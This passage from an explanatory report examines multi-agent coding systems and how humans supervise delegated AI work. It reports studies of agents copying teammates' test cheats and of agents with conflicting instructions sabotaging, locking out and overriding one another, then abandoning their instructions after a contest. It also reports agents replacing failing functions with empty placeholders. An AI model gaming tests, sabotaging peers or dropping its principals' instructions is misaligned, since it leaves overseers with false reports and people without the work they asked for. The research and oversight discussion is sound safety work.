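Mutual review was also unreliable. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. One likely reason is that a reviewer approves one part at a time, while missed patients can be noticed only when somebody runs the complete program. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. They suspect that having a reviewer may even make the other agents check less.

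The safety document barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed problems. It probably made them more cautious about their own parts, which would explain why it helps even when the team already has a safety lead. These explanations are less certain than the gains, because the researchers assigned the changes to the team at random but only observed how the agents behaved. On the news task, testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and a safety lead without a document had almost no effect. Using both closed about two thirds of the gap between the team and the single agent.

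These findings apply directly to a lead agent with subagents, though the gap might be smaller. The project manager in the experiment could run commands but couldn't edit files, whereas an ordinary lead agent can often repair the combined work itself.

### Cheating that spreads

An agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments (design and analysis fixed in advance) with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time.

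Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The records contained teammates' real submissions, so the agents that saw a cheat were more often working on problems that invite cheating. Vaid avoided this in another experiment by planting the cheats, and one accepted cheat raised Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was high largely because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without having seen anyone else do so.

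An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code still cheated. An accepted cheat seems to show other agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it, while a rejected one still shows them how. Warnings worked better when they came early. After a teammate warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

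The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a single cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat.

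Most of these results concern Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models, however, have copied cheats from teammates. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) paired various models with teammates that had learned to cheat in training. With one such teammate, Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in under 1%.

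Vaid's agents were peers, whereas subagents often can't see one another's work. Starting with an empty conversation may also protect subagents from picking up cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not far above the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

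Subagents that work in the same repository can read one another's code, and a lead agent can pass cheating down in its instructions. Hu and colleagues had a cheating agent write plans for other agents to carry out. The agents that followed the plans cheated on up to 41% of problems, depending on the model and the procedure, though Opus 5 cheated on no more than 3%. Some coordinating agents also gave the cheating agent more work because it had passed more tests.

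### Many agents, one choice

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 of them at the same moment in an early version of its game-building experiment, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name, which did no harm. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and they all began requesting capacity many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests would have worked well for a single agent, so testing one alone would not have revealed the problem.

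This also makes agreement between agents weaker evidence than it appears. *N* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth roughly this many independent ones:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents on the same model. Ten such agents are therefore equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. For agents on different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten are equivalent to about 2.2. Correlation also limits how much a second model helps as a checker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

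A lead agent is exposed to this problem whenever it asks five subagents the same question and treats a unanimous answer as confirmation. Giving the subagents different material should help, and Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more because their contexts differ.

Even a trivial difference between agents can be enough to help a group complete more work. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6 completed jobs to 7.25 with OpenAI's Sol and from about 5 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving all nine the same number didn't have this benefit, and Claude Haiku's agents all kept making the same choice whatever numbers they got. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that people are much better than language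 models at deliberately choosing differently from one another, even though the models reasoned correctly about why they should.

### A decisive fact that only one agent knows

Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know that the first candidate has more experience, but only one knows that she has lost the licence the job requires. The group has enough information to choose correctly if that agent speaks up and the others listen.

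Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investments and property, with 400 runs per model. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using the other Claude models chose it only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

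*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) describes a review of 65 studies in which human groups spent much more time on facts they all knew than on facts only one member had. Someone with a decisive fact may never mention it, or may drop it once the others agree with each other. *Consilience* (2026) reports that other tests have found many of the same failures in groups of language models.

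The experiment tested peers who discuss a decision and then vote. A lead agent that receives all the facts is more like the experiment's single agent, which did well. But if its subagents send only their recommendations, the lead agent may see three votes for the first candidate and one for the second, and be unable to tell that the one vote should decide the matter. Having subagents send the facts behind their recommendations would be safer.

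### Contradictory instructions

Anthropic also studied agents whose instructions conflicted. Three agents running the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own.

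The conflicts ended differently depending on the model. Across 120 runs, 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent shutting out the others or were still unsettled after four hours. Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached a truce only after one agent had shut out the others and then reversed this. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

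In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. A contest is better than sabotage, but in a real company two people would learn afterwards that their agents had dropped their instructions because of a contest they hadn't agreed to.

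Each of these agents had a reasonable instruction, so checking any one of them would have found nothing wrong. A lead agent has little reason to give its own subagents contradictory goals, so the risk is greater when two people each send an agent into the same project. At the online shop, one developer might ask for the payments upgrade while another asks her agent to keep the old library until her team has rewritten the refunds page. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in a real deployment inspired the experiment.

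### Agents that work for different people

Agents can get in each other's way even when the goals of the people they serve don't conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The teams did worse overall in every setting.

In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, separate agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. In larger teams, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Claude teams serving four or eight people outperformed the single agent when they had a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first.

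When agents placed group orders and bookings, letting only a lead agent complete the order worked no better than rerunning the failed cases. One person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the request but often hadn't read it yet. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. A company therefore has to find out why its agents fail to coordinate before it adds a lead.

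### From the laboratory to real work

Researchers designed these tasks so that something could go wrong, using incompatible goals, a faulty test, misleading shared facts and contradictory instructions. The results show how agents behave in such situations, but not how often those situations arise at work. Real projects do contain conflicting goals and bad tests, but a person may notice the problem and step in.

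The size of an effect can also depend on how the team is organised. On the sepsis task with Opus 4.1, Shen and colleagues found a gap of about 15 points between one agent and a team. Srinivasan and colleagues later found a gap of about 5 points with the same model and a differently organised team.

Newer Claude models have improved on some of these problems. Mythos 5 did far better than the others at using a fact that only one agent knew, and it nearly always settled conflicts with a truce. Opus 5 copied cheats much less often than Opus 4.7. Even so, about 15% of the Mythos 5 groups made the wrong choice when a single agent given the same facts almost always chose correctly.

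Diffusion of responsibility shows no such trend. Shen and colleagues found that the gap nearly closed between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on the sepsis and consulting tasks but did not change on news recommendations. Srinivasan and colleagues tested later models on the sepsis task and found a large gap again with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, though not with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task but the smallest on news recommendations, at 3 points, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another. It is also unclear how far this problem extends beyond Claude. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

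## How much supervision does delegated work need, and who can give it?

A person can check only a limited amount of work in a day, however many agents produce it. If the online shop's developer has four hours a day for review and needs 20 minutes to check a job properly, she can check 12 jobs. If her agents start using subagents and finish 60 jobs a day, she can check a fifth of them, spend four minutes on each, or find four colleagues with as much time as she has. Faster agents would only lengthen the queue for review, as in Demirer and colleagues' model.

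Twelve jobs may be optimistic, because checking is tiring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Agents had reduced the workload of 83% of them, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and 69% said line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the percentages don't describe developers as a whole. Like most evidence on supervision, the survey was about agents in general, not subagents.

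Management researchers call the number of people one manager can handle the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that it's crucial to establish how many AI agents a human expert can similarly oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The number will depend on the task and on how serious a mistake would be.

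### What a sample misses

Suppose 100 jobs contain five serious errors. The developer reviews 25 of them at random and catches 80% of the errors in those jobs. On average, the 25 jobs contain 1.25 errors (5 × 0.25) and she catches one (1.25 × 0.8), so four remain. Reading more carefully would hardly help, since even a perfect reviewer would leave 3.75 errors on average. In about one batch in three she would catch nothing, and she might conclude that her agents no longer need checking.

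She would catch more errors by checking the riskiest jobs. If four of the five errors are in the quarter of jobs that touch payments or customer data, checking that quarter would catch 3.2 errors and leave 1.8. She should still check a few other jobs at random, in case she is wrong about which jobs are risky. Random checks are also good at finding common faults. If agents skip a test in half their jobs, a random sample of ten will almost certainly reveal it.

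### Five ways to supervise an agent

| Method | What it catches | What it costs | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each action | A dangerous command before it runs | An interruption for every action | People click through because there are too many requests |
| Watching, with the power to interrupt | A wrong turn while it is still cheap to correct | Attention for as long as the agent runs | The person looks away, or several agents need her at once |
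| Reviewing results | Mistakes that are visible in the finished work | Time that grows with the amount of work | The harm is already done, or the mistake looks plausible |
| Automated checks | Whatever someone has written a test or rule for | Setup, upkeep and some false alarms | No test or rule covers the fault |
| Sampling | Common faults | As much time as the reviewer chooses to spend | Serious errors are rare |

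Subagents make the first three methods harder. Approval requests can come from agents the person isn't watching, several agents can go wrong at once, and the results reach her through a lead agent whose report may be inaccurate. Automated checks scale better, because the same program can check every subagent's actions. The developer can also include some subagents' transcripts in her sample, which would reveal faults that the lead agent didn't mention.

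### Approving every action

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing this default with "auto mode", in which an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, a single permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't fully explain their poor performance, since they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

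Using both the testers and the automated check would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the check missed.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers worked in an artificial project with nothing of their own at stake, and people may be more careful with their own files. A full comparison would also include how often the automated check blocks harmless commands. Even so, developers would have to be more than six times as alert as these testers to match the automated check. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

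Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be more careful about approving the agents' actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Code review can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete a file or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

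Warnings about the danger may not help much either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without checking it closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

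### Better supervision or complacency?

As the first section described, experienced Claude Code users rely less on manual approval but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic argues that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The interruption rate is weak evidence for either view. A user who approves actions by hand can object by refusing a request, but once approval is automatic, she has to interrupt. Part of the rise from 5% to 9% of turns may therefore be objections that users would earlier have made by refusing. The experienced users also let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and we can't tell from the logs whether they were watching.

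Other evidence suggests complacency. On Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step is less practical when a task has hundreds of them, but the result is that harder tasks get less supervision. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without a close look, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate.

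Reviewers may also relax when they check finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They also left 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

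Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had learned to trust the code would have kept inspecting it just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads better code carefully will also make fewer of them. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers didn't measure code quality directly, so they couldn't rule out that the code had improved.

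Approving fewer individual actions probably reduces safety only slightly, because these approvals catch few problems. But people are being complacent if they stop approving actions and don't replace the approvals with another form of oversight.

### What users correct

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their coding agents' logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to the result after 45.7% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it didn't work.

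In SWE-chat, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. The SWE-chat developers are early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. A language model identified the users' objections, and work that users abandoned completely may be missing from the logs.

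The agent passed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of the Claude Code sessions. The correction rates don't show whether a subagent or the main agent made the mistake.

Users who often correct an agent can still miss important problems. They objected about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when users and the agent shared the work. But in an automated scan, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it all. Some of the gap may reflect differences in the kinds of project. Users may never notice a security flaw, such as a form that lets an attacker read the database, because it can be harder to see than a broken button.

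People seem to take plans more seriously than permission requests. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to take an action. In SWE-chat, the step that ends planning made up 0.1% of the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also found that developers start overseeing agents during configuration and planning.

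A good time for the user to approve a plan is after the lead agent has divided the work and before any subagent starts. The plan takes little time to read, and a mistake in it affects everything that follows. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach.

### Matching the check to the job

Checking a job is worth the reviewer's time if

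chance of a serious error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of the check

If one job in twenty contains a serious error, the reviewer catches 80% of these errors, and each twenty-minute review costs $20, then reviewing every job saves money on average when an error would cost more than $500 (0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20).

The right kind of check also depends on whether anyone can undo the error. The shop can correct a wrong price, but it can't take back an email to 10,000 customers, so someone has to check the email before the agent sends it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the system automatically retry reversible tasks that fail, but stop or call in a person when a critical, irreversible task fails.

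| Job at the online shop | If it goes wrong | How easy it is to check | Suitable supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording help pages | Cheap and easy to undo | Quick to read | Automated checks and a sample |
| Upgrading the payments library | Costly, though the team can restore the old version | Fairly easy with good tests | Tests, then a person's review before release |
| Deleting old customer records | May be impossible to undo | Easy from a list of the records | A person approves the exact list first |
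| Recommending a supplier | Costly once the shop signs a contract | Hard, because no test can settle it | Someone who knows the market examines the evidence first |

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to approve each one properly. Anthropic used Claude to classify almost a million actions on its API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If software could recognise these actions reliably, someone who now approves 1,000 actions would have to approve only eight. The estimate is rough because Anthropic can't see everything that happens in its customers' systems. Even one irreversible action that the software missed could also do a lot of harm.

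Long jobs may also need checks along the way. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, calculates that a job with 20 steps, each depending on the last and 95% likely to succeed, has only a 36% chance of success (0.95^20). Real jobs may succeed more often because agents can repair some of their own mistakes. But if nobody checks until the end, a mistake in the third step can waste the 17 steps that follow. A good check after every five steps would limit the loss to five steps.

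### A million lines that nobody could review

Good tests can make it reasonable to delegate far more work than anyone could read. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a multi-agent system converted 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with up to about 64 agents running at once. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

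The change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, or roughly a year of full-time work.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. He also arranged the agents in loops, where one agent wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and they were told to assume that the code was wrong.

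He tried this on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output himself, and when something kept going wrong he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. When he told them to get the code to compile (turn into a program that can run), they began replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

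The rewrite passed all its tests on all six platforms but introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did.

In one case, the agents copied a line almost word for word, but Rust leaves that kind of line out of the version users receive, so the feature worked for developers who were debugging the program but failed for some users. In another, a temporary setting cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. The team has since fixed all 19.

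Nineteen known regressions are few for a program of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. But passing tests show only that the program does what the tests check, not whether it has security holes the tests don't cover, whether people will be able to maintain it, or whether the rewrite was a good idea. After merging, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing parts of the program continuously with generated input.

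Few projects suit this approach as well as Bun's Rust rewrite. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that it takes an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The rewrite also had an unusually clear goal, because the new program was supposed to behave like the old one. For a new feature, somebody first has to decide what correct behaviour is.

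### Who can judge the work?

The best supervisor understands the problem but doesn't have to be a programmer. In its study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to follow.

By the strictest measure, a session succeeded only if hard evidence, such as passing tests, showed that the user had achieved her goal. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and users with intermediate or greater expertise in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, experts still succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures compare similar kinds of work of similar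 value.

Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a company may not need its best expert for every check.

Claude judged users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that went well may have made the user look more expert. The study also could not show whether anyone later found a serious error in the work.

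Experts also create more work to check. Each of their requests set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. A company that encourages its most knowledgeable people to delegate as much as possible may use up its best reviewers' time.

### Does delegation weaken the skill that review needs?

Delegation seems to move developers towards work that involves more judgement. Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026), in *More Than Productivity?*, followed 2,305 GitHub developers for 33 weeks spanning the launch of Copilot's asynchronous agent in May 2025. Developers who delegated to the agent did more exploratory work without doing less to refine existing software. They also took on roles with more initiative and oversight. However, taking on such a role doesn't show that someone is good at it, and 33 weeks is too short to reveal a slow loss of skill.

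Most of today's reviewers learned their job by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. Someone who delegates from her first day at work will get much less of this practice. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, so they seem to take the risk to their skills seriously. This result doesn't show whether delegation would weaken those skills.

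The loss may not matter much, because reviewing is a form of practice and Anthropic's results suggest that understanding the problem matters more than being a programmer. But those results concern whether people got what they asked for. Finding a security hole in code that appears to work may still require someone who has written a lot of code.

The danger is probably greatest for beginners, who have the least skill to fall back on. A company could have them do some tasks without an agent, then compare their work with an agent's version. That would be slower, but in a few years the company will need people who can check agents' work.

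### Who answers for a subagent's work?

Authority passes down a chain of agents more easily than accountability does. If a developer instructs a lead agent, which instructs a subagent, which starts another subagent, the developer may be responsible for work by an agent she didn't know existed.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several rules for such chains:

- **Check first that the result is checkable.** An agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If nobody can, it should divide the task into smaller parts until somebody can.
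- **Pass on less authority at each step.** A subagent should receive only the permissions its own part requires. It may also need outside approval before it passes any of them on.
- **Make each agent answer for the one below.** If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, then B monitors C and sends A a signed report on C's work. A doesn't watch C directly, but checks whether B is capable of monitoring it.

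In the payments example, the lead agent could edit the payments code but give the searching subagent read-only access. The subagent would have to list any folder it couldn't open, and the lead agent would have to confirm that it had dealt with that list before reporting to the developer.

A signature proves who sent a report and that nobody has altered it, but the report can still be wrong. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that A must be able to trust B's checking, and suggest that an outside body could certify it. The developer would be safer if the report also came with evidence she could check herself, such as test results and the automatic list of unread files described earlier. The framework is a proposal, and it would take experiments to find out whether such chains catch enough errors to justify running them.

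Someone at the top still has to answer for the outcome. Alenezi argues that agents don't take on responsibility, so engineers remain accountable even for code they didn't write. Holding them accountable is reasonable only if they have enough time to check the code. A developer who can check 12 jobs a day can't properly answer for 60, and the manager who decided to run 60 should share the responsibility. Naming one person to oversee all the work, like the safety lead in the sepsis experiment, helps only if that person has the time and authority to act.

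### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. Organisations that use such a system must follow its provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. Providers must design the system so that its overseers can override or stop it, and can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

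These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

These rules would normally apply to an agent that ranks the shop's job applicants, whether or not it uses subagents, but not to one that updates the shop's website. The Act sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. But an employer that sends its overseer 60 rankings a day when she has time to examine 12 would find it hard to argue that she has the support the law requires.
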